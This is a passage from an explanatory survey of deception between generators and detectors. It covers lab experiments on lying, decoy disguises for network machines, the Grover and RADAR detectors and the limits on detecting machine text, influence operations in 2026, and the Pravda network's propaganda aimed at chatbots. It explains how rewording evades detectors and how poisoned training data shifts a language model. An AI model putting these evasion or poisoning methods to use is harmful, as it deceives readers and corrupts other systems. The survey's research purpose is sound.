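Each player tries to win by as many points as possible. Suppose the generator reports 7. If the predictor accepts, it falls 4 points behind. If it rejects, it goes 10 ahead if the report is a lie and 9 behind if it is true. It should therefore reject if the chance of a lie is above 26%. For a report of 2, the chance of a lie would have to be above 56%.

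The experiment had 212 students, who each played 100 rounds and switched roles after every round. They believed they were playing another person, but the opponent was a computer. After the practice rounds, they saw only the running scores, so they could not easily learn how the computer behaved. The researchers compared four models of how people choose a lie:

- Everyone exaggerates by a similar small amount because large lies feel wrong.
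- Some people always tell the truth, and the rest exaggerate by a small amount.
- Liars want points but expect the opponent to reject reports at random, so they tell the biggest lie possible.
- Liars expect the opponent to think about what a liar would do, and choose a lie that is both rewarding and believable.

The last model uses levels of reasoning, as Tian and colleagues' penny-matching program did, but each player responds to a weighted mix of opponents at different levels. Only this model predicts that people will report more red marbles when the box contains more of them.

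The table shows the average lie when the generator has drawn five red marbles, estimated from a line fitted to all the lies. It also shows the report that predictors were most likely to accept.

| Red marbles in the box | Average lie, generator gains from red | Average lie, generator gains from blue | Most accepted report, generator gains from red | Most accepted report, generator gains from blue |
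|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.80 | 3.64 | 2.52 | 5.36 |
| 50% | 5.48 | 5.00 | 3.61 | 6.64 |
| 80% | 6.33 | 5.52 | 4.59 | 7.05 |

People's lies varied with the contents of the box, as the model of mutual reasoning predicts. They also lied more when the truth was worse for them. When red marbles earned points, the odds of lying fell by about a quarter with each extra red marble drawn. Predictors considered motives as well as probability. If they had judged reports by probability alone, they would have been most likely to accept reports of 2, 5 and 8 in both versions of the game.

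When 20% of the marbles in the box were red, generators who gained from red appear to have reported an average of 4.80 after drawing five red ones, which is odd because underreporting would lower their own score. This is probably because draws of five reds are rare with such a box, so the estimate depends mostly on draws with fewer reds.

A second experiment, with 258 students, tested whether liars consider what the other person believes. The predictor saw only part of the box through a window, while the generator saw the whole box and the part in the window. The predictor's view accounted for about 12% of the variation in lies, and the generator's own view for only 0.3%. The liars therefore adapted their lies to their audience, although what they knew about the whole box also influenced their guesses about what the predictor believed.

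The model of mutual reasoning matched the direction of these results, but this was a weak test because all three rival models imply that the contents of the box do not affect lies. The researchers compared general patterns and did not test how closely the model fitted each person. They concluded that people reason at least two steps deep but could not say how much deeper. A liar who simply expects opponents to reject unlikely reports would also adapt their lies to the contents of the box.

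An earlier version of the experiment, reported in *Designing good deception*, had a similar problem. Oey, Schachner and Vul compared mutual reasoning with an "oracle" model that knew exactly how the computer opponent behaved. The two models predicted much the same behaviour, so a player who had learned how the computer behaved would have been hard to distinguish from one who reasoned about a rational opponent. A follow-up with 71 students removed the feedback, which made such learning less likely. The students still adjusted to the contents of the box, and the reported number they rejected half the time rose from 5.2 to 7.3 to 8.8 as the share of red marbles increased.

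People can also estimate the truth from a report they believe is false. In *Inferring truth from lies* (Oey and Vul, 2022), the generator drew 100 marbles and could click on them to change their colours before showing them to the predictor. The predictor knew whether the generator wanted the estimate to be too high or too low. In one condition, each change took one click. In the other, the first change took one click, the second two, and so on, so ten changes took 55 clicks instead of ten.

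The 131 participants changed an average of about 7.4 marbles when changes were easy and 2.5 when they were hard. As predictors, they corrected in the right direction, and by about four marbles more when changes were easy. Across the four combinations of goal and difficulty, the average correction mirrored the average lie, with a correlation of −0.98, although four points are very few. Across individuals, the correlation was weaker, at −0.57. Those who told bigger lies also made bigger corrections, which suggests that people judge a liar partly by what they would do themselves.

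That method can go wrong. The computer's lies averaged five marbles in both conditions, so the same correction would have been right in both. Participants could not have known this without feedback, but the result shows how a liar can fool someone who understands the game. If a liar exaggerates more than the listener would, the listener is likely to correct for only part of the lie.

### Hiding a network's valuable machines

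In computer security, the defender can be the one who deceives. An intruder scans a network to predict which machine is worth attacking, and the defender alters what the scan shows. Defenders also plant fake files and set up honeypots, which are decoy machines that exist only to attract attacks. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) proposed that a learning system could feed disinformation to its attacker. For example, a spam filter could give misleading results to a spammer who sends it test messages.

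Shi, Procaccia and colleagues (2019), in *Learning and Planning in the Feature Deception Problem*, worked out how a defender should disguise its machines. Each machine has features, such as its operating system and the services it runs. The defender can change only how these appear, and each change uses part of a budget. An attack on a machine does the same damage whatever the machine looks like.

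The intruder attacks machine i with probability f(xᵢ) / Σ f(xⱼ), where the sum covers all the machines and:

f(xᵢ) = exp(Σ wₖxᵢₖ)

Here xᵢₖ is the apparent value of feature k on machine i, and wₖ measures how much that feature attracts the intruder. The defender can learn these weights from past attacks or from attacks on honeypots. For any two machines s and t:

ln(P(s)/P(t)) = Σ wₖ(xₛₖ − xₜₖ)

Suppose two honeypots look identical except that one appears to run a database, and intruders attack that one three times as often. The weight for databases is then ln 3, or about 1.1. The defender can learn all the weights by varying one feature at a time, which takes as many set-ups as there are features. The number of attacks needed grows only polynomially with the number of features, and in simulations it was much lower than the proven bound.

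An intruder who knows about this could attack unattractive machines to mislead the defender, a form of poisoning. Shi and colleagues proved that the learned preferences stay roughly right if such attacks are rare enough, but the guarantee is weak. With ten machines and six features, the error limit rises from 10% to 30% if up to about one attack in 2,400 is misleading, and the proof doesn't cover larger shares.

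Even when the defender knows the weights, finding the best disguise on a limited budget is NP-hard, and this is true even if there is only one binary feature. Without a budget limit or other restrictions, the problem is easy. The defender would make the least valuable machines as attractive as possible and the most valuable ones as unattractive as possible, and would only have to decide where to divide the two groups.

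The proof shows that a fast method for choosing disguises would also solve the knapsack problem, which asks whether any set of items has enough total value while staying within a weight limit. Each item becomes a machine, and switching on the machine's feature costs as much as the item weighs. The more valuable the item, the less damage an attack on its machine does. An attack on one extra machine would cause a very large loss. Switching on another machine's feature makes that machine twice as attractive to attackers, which draws attacks away from the extra one. The defender's expected loss falls to a certain level only if the chosen items have enough total value. Shi and colleagues therefore used an approximate method, which handled networks of up to 200 machines.

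The case study is a credit bureau with ten machines. SMTP is used for sending email, SQL for databases, HTTP for web pages, and NetBIOS and Samba for sharing files.

| Machines | Real features | Loss if attacked |
|---|---|---|
| 2 mail servers | Windows, SMTP, NetBIOS | 0.1 |
| 1 web server | Windows, HTTP | 0.2 |
| 2 application servers | Windows, SQL, NetBIOS | 0.3 |
| 3 database servers | Linux, SQL, SMTP, Samba | 0.4 |
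| 2 database servers with more data | Linux, SQL, SMTP, Samba | 0.8 |

One simulated intruder wants to steal data and looks for computers running Linux, SMTP and SQL. If no computer is disguised, it chooses at random among the five database servers, and the average loss is 0.56. The defender has a budget of 10. Making one mail server appear to run Linux and SQL, without NetBIOS, uses 8, and hiding SMTP on the two most valuable database servers uses the other 2. The intruder now chooses among the mail server and the three less valuable database servers, and the average loss falls to 0.325.

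Another simulated intruder tries to take over Windows machines that run NetBIOS. The defender hides NetBIOS on the two application servers, so the intruder attacks only the mail servers. The average loss falls from 0.2 to 0.1.

These results depend on the intruder believing what the machines appear to be. An intruder who knew that the bureau's database servers all run SMTP and Samba could spot every disguise used against the data thief, because the two most valuable servers lack SMTP when disguised and the false one lacks Samba. Shi and colleagues note that their model can include an intruder who avoids machines that look too good to be true, but the defender would have to learn about this tendency from the intruder's attacks. They left for later work the question of how the intruder's suspicions change over repeated attacks.

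In *Learning Generative Deception Strategies in Combinatorial Masking Games*, Wu, Kamhoua and colleagues (2021) assumed an intruder who knows the defender's strategy and applies Bayes' rule. The defender can hide features but not falsify them, and the intruder sees which ones are hidden. The intruder then picks one method of attack, which works on every machine with the matching weakness. Wu and colleagues represented both sides as neural networks and trained them alternately, much as in a generative adversarial network. On small problems, the resulting strategies were close to the exact solution, and they protected the computer network better than hiding features at random.

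Hiding a feature can work even against such an intruder. Suppose a machine is equally likely to run Windows or Linux, and the intruder has one attack for each. If the defender hides the operating system only when it is Windows, the intruder will know that a hidden system is Windows. If the defender always hides it, the intruder can only guess, and the attack fails half the time.

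## Machine-written news and the detectors trained against it

In 2019, people still wrote most online disinformation, but language models had begun to produce passable articles. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues built Grover, a model that both writes and detects false news, to test how well a machine could do each (*Defending Against Neural Fake News*, 2019). In this game, the generator writes the whole article, and the predictor has to decide whether a person or a machine wrote it.

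### Grover as forger and detector

Zellers and colleagues call the two players the adversary and the verifier. The adversary wants stories that spread or persuade and look real to both readers and the verifier. The verifier can study unlimited real news but only a few of the adversary's stories, because a platform mostly gets its examples from accounts it has already blocked.

Grover was trained on 120 gigabytes of articles from 5,000 news sites. It treats an article as five parts (site, date, authors, headline and body) and can write any of them from the others. A user who supplies a headline and the name of a newspaper gets an article in roughly that newspaper's style. Training the largest version cost about $25,000.

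Paid raters then judged 400 news and propaganda articles, with both kinds written by people and by Grover. They rated Grover's news lower than the human-written news, but its propaganda higher than the original. Articles from known propaganda sites averaged 2.19 out of 3 for trustworthiness, and Grover's versions averaged 2.42. The raters judged whether an article read as if it came from a trustworthy source, which is mainly a question about style. They did not say whether they believed it.

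For the detection test, Grover generated new bodies for 10,000 articles from April 2019, a month after its training data ended. Another 10,000 articles from the same month kept their human-written bodies. The researchers trained each detector on 5,000 articles of each kind and tested it on 8,000 others. The table shows each detector's accuracy on single articles, where guessing would score 50%.

| Detector | Parameters | Against the largest Grover | Against the smallest Grover |
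|---|---|---|---|
| Grover, largest | 1.5 billion | 91.6% | 99.8% |
| Grover, medium | 355 million | 79.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-2 | 355 million | 70.1% | 88.0% |
| BERT | 340 million | 68.0% | 93.7% |
| FastText | 11 million | 63.8% | 70.0% |

Zellers and colleagues concluded that Grover was itself the best detector of the articles it generated. Much of its lead over other detectors came from its size, since the medium version beat GPT-2 by only about nine points. The largest detector was also nearly a copy of the generator, because it started from an earlier stage of the same training run, an advantage a platform would rarely have. A detector trained on at most a few hundred articles from the largest Grover, supplemented with articles from the medium one, was about 78% accurate. Without the supplement, it did little better than guessing.

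A near-copy of the generator helps detect its text because of how language models choose words. At each step, the model gives every possible next word a probability and draws one. Sometimes it draws a very unlikely word, and the text drifts further from normal writing as it gets longer. Developers therefore often exclude the least likely words, but their absence also distinguishes the text from human writing. Suppose the excluded words together make up 4% of the probability at each step, and people use such words 4% of the time. All of the model's texts would contain none of them, but only about 1.7% of 100-word human texts would. A detector that ranks words as the generator does can detect this difference because it can identify which words the generator would have excluded.

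### Training a detector against a rewriter

An opponent can remove many of these traces by having a second model reword the text. Hu, Chen and Ho (2023), in *RADAR*, prepared a detector for this by training it against a rewriter. A third model, which does not change, supplies the machine text by continuing the openings of 160,000 web documents. Training then repeats four steps:

1. The rewriter rewords some of the machine text.
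2. The detector estimates the probability that a person wrote the result.
3. The rewriter receives that probability as a reward and adjusts its weights to earn more.
4. The detector trains on human text, the original machine text and the reworded text.

This resembles a generative adversarial network, but the usual method for training one does not work directly on words. RADAR therefore trains its rewriter with reinforcement learning. The rewriter tries different wordings and becomes more likely to produce those that earned a high reward. RADAR is also meant to produce a good detector rather than a good rewriter, so it keeps the detector and stops training when the detector no longer improves.

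The reward depends only on the detector's answer, so the rewriter is not penalized for changing the meaning, although a real propagandist, like a spammer, would lose something by doing so. Even so, the rewritten text did not become nonsense. When GPT-3.5-Turbo compared rewrites of 100 documents, it rated the trained rewriters above the untrained one.

Hu and colleagues scored detectors by the area under the ROC curve, or AUROC. A detector gives each text a suspicion score, and its user chooses the score above which to flag a text. The ROC curve plots the share of machine texts caught against the share of human texts wrongly flagged, for every possible threshold. The area under it is the chance that a random machine text looks more suspicious than a random human one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These are averages over text from eight language models and four kinds of writing:

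| Detector | Original machine text | Reworded by RADAR's rewriter | Reworded by GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADAR | 0.856 | 0.922 | 0.857 |
| OpenAI's 2019 detector | 0.900 | 0.806 | 0.627 |
| Log rank (how predictable each word is) | 0.904 | 0.209 | 0.426 |

A score of 0.209 means the detector usually rated the reworded machine text as more human than real human text. RADAR did slightly worse than the other detectors on unaltered text but much better on reworded text, even when a model it had not trained against did the rewording.

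However, GPT-3.5-Turbo was only instructed to make the text sound more human and did not see RADAR's outputs, so it was not optimized to evade the detector. The paper's acknowledgements thank two people for examples that weakened RADAR. RADAR was also less reliable on essays by non-native English speakers. With text reworded by GPT-3.5-Turbo, it scored 0.763 on these essays, compared with 0.955 on news.

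### A limit on every detector

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, derived a limit that applies to any detector. Let V be the total variation distance between human and machine text, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources give to any set of texts. If V is 0.2, no test can flag machine texts more than 20 percentage points more often than it flags human ones. In general:

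share of machine texts caught ≤ share of human texts flagged + V

The ROC curve therefore cannot rise above a line that starts at V, climbs at 45 degrees and levels off at 1. The area under that line is the whole square minus a triangle with two sides of length 1 − V:

AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − V)²/2 = 1/2 + V − V²/2

For V = 0.2, the limit is 0.68. A detector allowed to wrongly flag only 1% of human texts could then catch at most 21% of machine texts. Catching 90% at the same false-alarm rate would require a V of at least 0.89.

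The formula is a theorem, but the pessimistic conclusion also depends on V shrinking as language models improve. Sadasivan and colleagues found that measured V shrank in two tests. In one, they used artificial sequences of three symbols, for which they could calculate V exactly. In the other, they used four sizes of GPT-2 and sorted the whole vocabulary into five groups so they could estimate V. Merging words into groups can only hide differences, so the second test does not show how large the true distance was or whether it shrank. Chatbots also receive further training to give helpful answers, which may move their writing away from ordinary human prose.

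The same researchers showed that repeated rewording weakened every type of detector they tried, usually with only a slight loss of text quality. An opponent can also make a detector flag something a person wrote, which a malicious teacher could use against an innocent student.

### More text from the same source

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues accepted the formula in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) but objected that a detector can often examine more than one text from the same source. A social media account, for example, may have hundreds of posts. The distance between a hundred human posts and a hundred machine posts is much greater than the distance between one of each, and it approaches 1 as the number of posts grows.

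Suppose 60% of machine posts and 40% of human posts contain a certain phrase, and the posts differ in no other way. V is then 0.2. A detector that sees one post will be right 60% of the time. If it judges an account by whether most of 25 posts contain the phrase, it will be right about 85% of the time, and with 101 posts about 98%. Chakraborty and colleagues estimate that the number of posts needed grows with 1/V², so halving V requires about four times as many.

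The example assumes that the posts are independent, that they all come from the same source and that the detector knows how both sources write. Chakraborty and colleagues extended their result to posts that depend on one another. Mixed authorship is a harder problem. If the account's owner writes half the posts by hand, the phrase appears in about 50% of all the account's posts, and the detector has to distinguish that rate from 40%.

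*Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey, criticises the limit for leaving out the length and number of texts. But the two results are compatible, because V depends on how much text the detector has to judge. It may be small for a sentence and close to 1 for a long article by the same model. Detection is therefore harder for a teacher with one short essay, the situation that worried Sadasivan and colleagues, than for a platform with an account's full history.

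### False alarms in practice

A detector's AUROC does not show how many human-written texts it will wrongly flag. OpenAI released a classifier in January 2023 and withdrew it that July. In a difficult test, it caught 26% of machine-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written ones. If 100 of 1,000 student essays were machine-written, the classifier would flag 26 of them at those rates, along with 81 human-written essays, so about three in four flags would be wrong.

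The best detectors had improved greatly by 2025. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas compared three commercial detectors with an open-source one on many kinds and lengths of text. The best, Pangram, almost never mistook human writing for machine writing or the reverse, even on very short passages and on text altered by tools meant to make it look human. It was the only detector that could keep false alarms to 0.5% without losing accuracy. At that rate, the 900 honest essays would lead to four or five false accusations. People who often use chatbots for writing can also detect machine-written text well. In a 2025 study by Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer, the majority vote of five such people was wrong on only one of 300 articles.

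Detectors could get results this good only if V was still close to 1 for whole articles, so the models of that time were not near the theoretical limit. Newer models have replaced them, and the error rates may be different now.

### Machine-written is not the same as false

The detectors in the Grover paper learned to distinguish machine-written articles from human-written ones, although the paper is titled "Defending Against Neural Fake News". All the human-written articles in the detection test were ordinary news, and none came from the propaganda sites. A detector could therefore score 100% without being able to recognise false statements written by people.

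To see how much this matters, suppose that one article in ten is false and that machines write a fifth of both the true and the false ones:

| | Written by people | Written by machines |
|---|---|---|
| True | 720 | 180 |
| False | 80 | 20 |

A perfect detector of machine text flags 200 of these 1,000 articles. Only 20 of the 200 are false, the same one in ten as among all the articles, and the detector leaves the other 80 false articles unflagged. A flag is evidence that an article is false only if liars are more likely than honest writers to use machines. That was a fair assumption in 2019, when few newsrooms used language models, but it weakens as honest writers take up the same tools.

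Zellers and colleagues acknowledged that their detectors relied mainly on statistical features of the text "rather than evidence", whereas a person checks a story against what they know of the world. They also pointed out that some sites already published accurate news that programs had written from templates. RADAR comes closer to detecting wording alone. In one of its tests, human-written articles that GPT-3.5-Turbo had reworded counted as machine-written, although people had supplied all the content.

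### Two campaigns in 2026

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes a Russian operation in Latin America and an Iranian one that posed as Western journalists. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, an article for the security news site The Record, gives these details:

| | Russian operation | Iranian operation |
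|---|---|---|
| What ChatGPT did | Wrote fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings | Improved long articles; drafted pitches to editors, internal reports and batches of comments |
| What people did | Ran a front research centre, whose local staff did original research | Invented seven journalists and offered their articles to editors |
| What spread | Some false claims, widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials | Nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets; the comments attracted little attention |

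Huo (2026) reported for NPR, in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, that the Russian operatives also used the chatbot to update their bosses. OpenAI judged that both campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", though AI made some of the work easier. OpenAI sees only what people do with its own models, so it may have missed uses of other companies' tools.

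A detector of machine text would have helped little against either campaign. The research centre's employees wrote most of its articles and apparently did not know that they worked for Russians. A detector would correctly have classified those articles as human-written, and many may have been accurate, but readers were deceived about who was paying for them. A detector might have flagged the Iranian articles, but it might also flag an honest column by someone who writes in a second language and uses ChatGPT to correct it.

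Information about the accounts was more revealing. One invented journalist, "Ervin B. Hoskins", was supposedly an American freelance writer. Instagram's records placed his account in Iran, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) recounts that by then his articles had appeared in Daily Kos, Middle East Monitor and a small Florida newspaper.

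An earlier Russian campaign appears to have relied mostly on copied articles. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* exposed the International Burke Institute, which claimed to be a community of experts based in Israel. Of 36 sampled articles under its experts' names, 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, according to Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*.

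### Audience, trust and repetition

In the game between a writer and a detector, the writer wins once the text passes, but a propagandist also needs people to read it. OpenAI rates campaigns from 1 to 6 on the Breakout Scale, according to how far they spread beyond their own accounts. The table gives some of its ratings.

| Campaign | Main method | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Two Chinese campaigns on American AI debates, 2026 | Fake social media accounts | 1 and 2 |
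| A mass-commenting campaign | Comments on Facebook and TikTok | 2 |
| A Chinese campaign in Latin America | Long articles in established media | 4 |
| The Russian operation in Latin America, 2026 | Front organisation, forgeries and planted stories | 5 |

CyberScoop reports the two lowest ratings, and Lautman (2026) reports the highest in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*. In the mass-commenting campaign, OpenAI found that most comments received no replies, likes or shares. The campaigns that went furthest relied on the credibility of a newspaper, a research centre or a public office. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, and OpenAI both chose and rated them. But they fit what its investigator Ben Nimmo told NPR in a report carried by Michigan Public (2024), that AI helps with volume and translation but not with the main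 difficulty, which is reaching people in a way that seems credible.

The game also leaves out repetition, because the detector judges each article on its own. A reader who sees the same claim in five places may think it has five independent sources. Suppose the reader thinks a claim has a 10% chance of being true, and a decent outlet is twice as likely to report it if it is true as if it is false. By Bayes' rule, one report raises the chance to 18%, and five independent reports raise it to 78%. If all five come from one office, the correct figure is still 18%, and the reader is mistaken about how the generator works, not about any one text.

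The Russian operation built this kind of false support in stages. Lautman describes how operatives posing as education officials in Lima sent schools instructions to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whom Russian propagandists use to portray Ukraine as a Nazi state. By the operatives' own account, some schools complied and sent back photographs. Stories about the events then appeared in Peruvian and Polish media, and a Polish member of the European Parliament responded to one. If the schools did take part, the later reports described real events, and a fact-checker who checked only whether they took place would have confirmed the story.

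The operatives' own account is not fully reliable, because they also misled their superiors in Russia, who had to judge the campaign from their reports. OpenAI found that some of the reports they wrote with ChatGPT exaggerated their successes or took credit for events they had not caused.

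## Propaganda written for chatbots to absorb

The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites that published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, the sites republish material from Russian state media, pro-Kremlin influencers and government agencies. The network has few human readers. Some of its pages get about 1,000 visitors a month, while the website of the Russian state channel RT gets more than 14.4 million visits, according to the German broadcaster DW. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, concluded that the network aims its articles at chatbots. The network is the generator, and the predictor is a chatbot that has to judge which claims are true.

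The evidence of intent is thin. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025), a NewsGuard report, quotes John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist based in Moscow, telling a conference of Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". So at least one propagandist had the idea of influencing AI, but the network's operators may have had other reasons for publishing. The network's low traffic doesn't prove that it was written for chatbots, because a cheap automated operation whose managers count articles instead of readers would also have few visitors.

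### Why one audit found 33% and another 5%

In March 2025, NewsGuard published a test that used three kinds of prompt to question ten chatbots about 15 false claims the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of their answers. All ten did so at least once, and seven cited Pravda articles directly, according to the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found a much lower rate in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review. They put 13 yes-or-no questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. They adapted five questions from NewsGuard's audit and based five more on obscure stories from Pravda sites. The other three concerned well-known claims, such as that NATO forces fight in Ukraine. They asked each chatbot every question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern,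 which produced 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) confirmed a false claim. Pravda sites were cited in 34 answers (8%), but only four of those used the link to support a false claim.

No answer about the three well-known claims cited Pravda. The researchers therefore attributed citations of Pravda to "data voids", topics that reliable sources have covered so little that a search mostly finds unreliable ones.

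Several differences between the two audits could explain the gap. A plain yes-or-no question that also asks for sources encourages a chatbot to check the claim. Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and for counting answers that mentioned a claim but flagged it as disinformation. NewsGuard did not publish all its prompts, so outsiders cannot recalculate its figure under a stricter rule.

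The results also depended on which chatbots were tested. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false answers in the Harvard study, and Copilot gave 28 of the 34 answers that cited Pravda. Gemini never cited the network, so most of the false answers are not evidence that Pravda misled a chatbot. The 5% figure is also less precise than one would expect from 416 answers, because they came from only 13 questions and a different set could have produced a very different rate.

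An article in Riddle argues that data voids and deliberate manipulation can both be part of the explanation. A void explains why a false article ends up in a chatbot's answer, but not why someone published it. Alyukov and colleagues doubt that Pravda targets data voids, because it republishes popular and obscure stories alike. But a generator that doesn't know what users will ask can fill many voids by publishing on everything.

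### What later audits measured

NewsGuard also tests chatbots on false claims about the news in general. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that chatbots repeated such claims in response to 18% of prompts in August 2024 and 35% a year later. However, according to a NewsGuard press release, they declined to answer 31% of the prompts in 2024 and none in 2025. Among the prompts they answered, the rate rose from about 26% to 35%, a much smaller increase. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) puts the rate for January 2026 at just over 28%.

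Other audits focused on Russian sources. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), written for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, examined how often chatbots cite Russian state-linked sources. According to The Insider, the rate was 11% for neutral questions, 18% for biased ones and 24% for openly manipulative ones. Demos, a British think tank, tested chatbots on claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which Yevgeny Prigozhin created. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that 52% of 3,000 answers from five models rebutted the claims, while 31% used them without mentioning their source.

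The Global Disinformation Index (GDI) looked for the worst case in *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) by questioning Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large only on topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promoted and mainstream outlets barely covered. Greene and Shapiro ran a much broader test in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026). They collected nearly 90,000 answers from five models to 6,000 questions, which a program wrote from Kremlin propaganda and from ordinary news about Ukraine.

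| Audit | Questions | What the audit counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | 15 false claims from Pravda sites | Repeating the claim | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 yes-or-no questions, mostly on obscure claims | Confirming the claim | 5% |
| Maristany de las Casas | Neutral, biased and manipulative questions | Citing a Russian state-linked source | 18% |
| Demos, as reported by InternetUA | Claims by one Russian organisation | Supporting or amplifying the claim | About 17% |
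| GDI | Topics in data voids | Repeating the claim, even with a warning | 70% and 71% |
| Greene and Shapiro | 6,000 questions from propaganda and news | Agreeing with a Kremlin narrative | Under 10% |

GDI's rates are so high partly because they include answers that repeated a claim and then cast doubt on it. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it (about 20% of all its answers), and Mistral did so in 48% (about 34% of all its answers).

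Greene and Shapiro's result is the best guide for someone who asks ordinary questions about the war. The rate was under 10% even for questions drawn from propaganda, and lower for questions drawn from the news. GDI's result applies to a user who asks about an obscure claim that only Russian sites report. Neither audit shows how often real users ask such questions.

### Training or live search

A propaganda article can influence a chatbot through its training data or through web search. If developers include the article in the training data, it can change the model's weights, and the effect may last until they retrain the model. If the chatbot finds the article in a web search while answering a question, the article becomes part of the model's input and does not change the weights. Only the first is poisoning in the strict sense, while the second is closer to altering the input of a trained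 classifier. NewsGuard's summary refers to "retrieved data", but the Alliance for Securing Democracy describes the same findings as evidence about training data.

Most of the evidence suggests that propaganda reaches chatbots through live search. When GDI asked whether Russia had captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not, Claude cited Russian reports from July 2026 and said it had found no independent confirmation, so it was clearly using search results. All the chatbots in the Harvard study could also search the web and chose when to do so (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025, *Additional methodological details appendix for “LLMs grooming or data voids?”*). Mezha reports that NewsGuard's McKenzie Sadeghi attributes the rise in false answers between 2024 and 2025 to real-time search. Asking the same model the same questions with search on and off would be a more direct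 test.

Propaganda can also influence chatbots through their training data, but the best evidence concerns Chinese state media. Waight, Yang and colleagues found in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* that 1.64% of the Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, an open training dataset, matched state-coordinated media. They then trained an existing model, Llama-2-13b, on more of this material. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers to Chinese-language questions about Chinese politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's in nearly 80% of comparisons.

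This experiment trained the model on concentrated state media after its main training, and it measured how favourable the model's tone was rather than whether the model treated particular false claims as true. The experiment shows that state media can influence a model through training, but not that Pravda has done so.

### Choosing data for someone else's learner

Vorobeychik formulates deliberate poisoning as a two-level problem. The generator picks the altered data that maximise its gain minus its cost, given that the learner will then choose the settings that minimise its total loss on those data.

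Suppose a learner estimates a number from 99 honest reports with an average of 10. If its loss is the squared distance between its estimate and each report, its best estimate is the average. A generator that adds one false report, z, changes the estimate to:

(990 + z)/100

Suppose the generator gains 1 for each unit it adds to the estimate and loses (z − 10)²/20,000 for a false report. Raising z increases the gain at a rate of 0.01 per unit and the loss at a rate of (z − 10)/10,000 per unit. These rates are equal at z = 110, so the generator does best there. The estimate rises to 11, and the generator gains 1 and loses 0.5.

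The calculation is easy here because the learner's answer is a simple average. No such formula exists for a large neural network, so the generator would have to train a model to find out exactly how a given set of documents affects its answers. Vorobeychik notes that researchers often make the problem manageable by assuming a simpler learner. The generator can publish millions of articles without doing this calculation, but it can't be sure what effect they will have.

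### How much false data a learner can withstand

Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, proved a limit that applies to every learning method. In their model, each training example has a probability β of coming from an adversary with unlimited computing power who knows everything about the learner's current state. To guarantee an error rate below e, the learner needs:

β < e/(1 + e)

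For an error rate of 10%, the limit is 0.1/1.1, or about 9%.

The proof describes two situations that have different correct answers but produce identical training data. Suppose a learner must work out which kinds of news site are reliable. It knows that national newspapers are, but either local papers or blogs could be unreliable. It receives 110 examples labelled "reliable", 10 of them from the generator.

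| | National papers | Local papers | Blogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest examples if blogs are unreliable | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| Generator adds | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Honest examples if local papers are unreliable | 90 | 0 | 10 |
| Generator adds | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| What the learner sees in either case | 90 | 10 | 10 |

The learner gets the same data either way, so it can only guess. If it accepts local papers and rejects blogs when the opposite is correct, it rejects 10% of the reliable sites. The generator can disguise the examples labelled "unreliable" in the same way, so accepting or rejecting both kinds does not solve the problem.

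In general, the honest examples of the doubtful kind make up (1 − β)e of the data, and the false ones make up β. The two situations look identical when these are equal:

β = (1 − β)e, so β = e/(1 + e)

A generator with a larger share of the data can keep the match exact by submitting honest examples some of the time. Collecting more data doesn't help, because the new data will have the same mixture.

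Below the limit, learning is often possible. Kearns and Li showed that a rule that disagrees with as few examples as possible will be accurate enough if the sample is large enough and β, the fraction of false data, is below e/4, where e is the allowed error rate. When e is 10%, e/4 is 2.5%. However, finding such a rule may take impractically long.

Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, studied an adversary who sees the whole training set before deciding which examples to corrupt. For efficient learners that must work with any distribution of data, seeing the whole set makes essentially no difference to the rate of corruption they can tolerate. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, though, this adversary can do far more harm when the learner only has to handle one particular distribution.

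### The study of 250 documents

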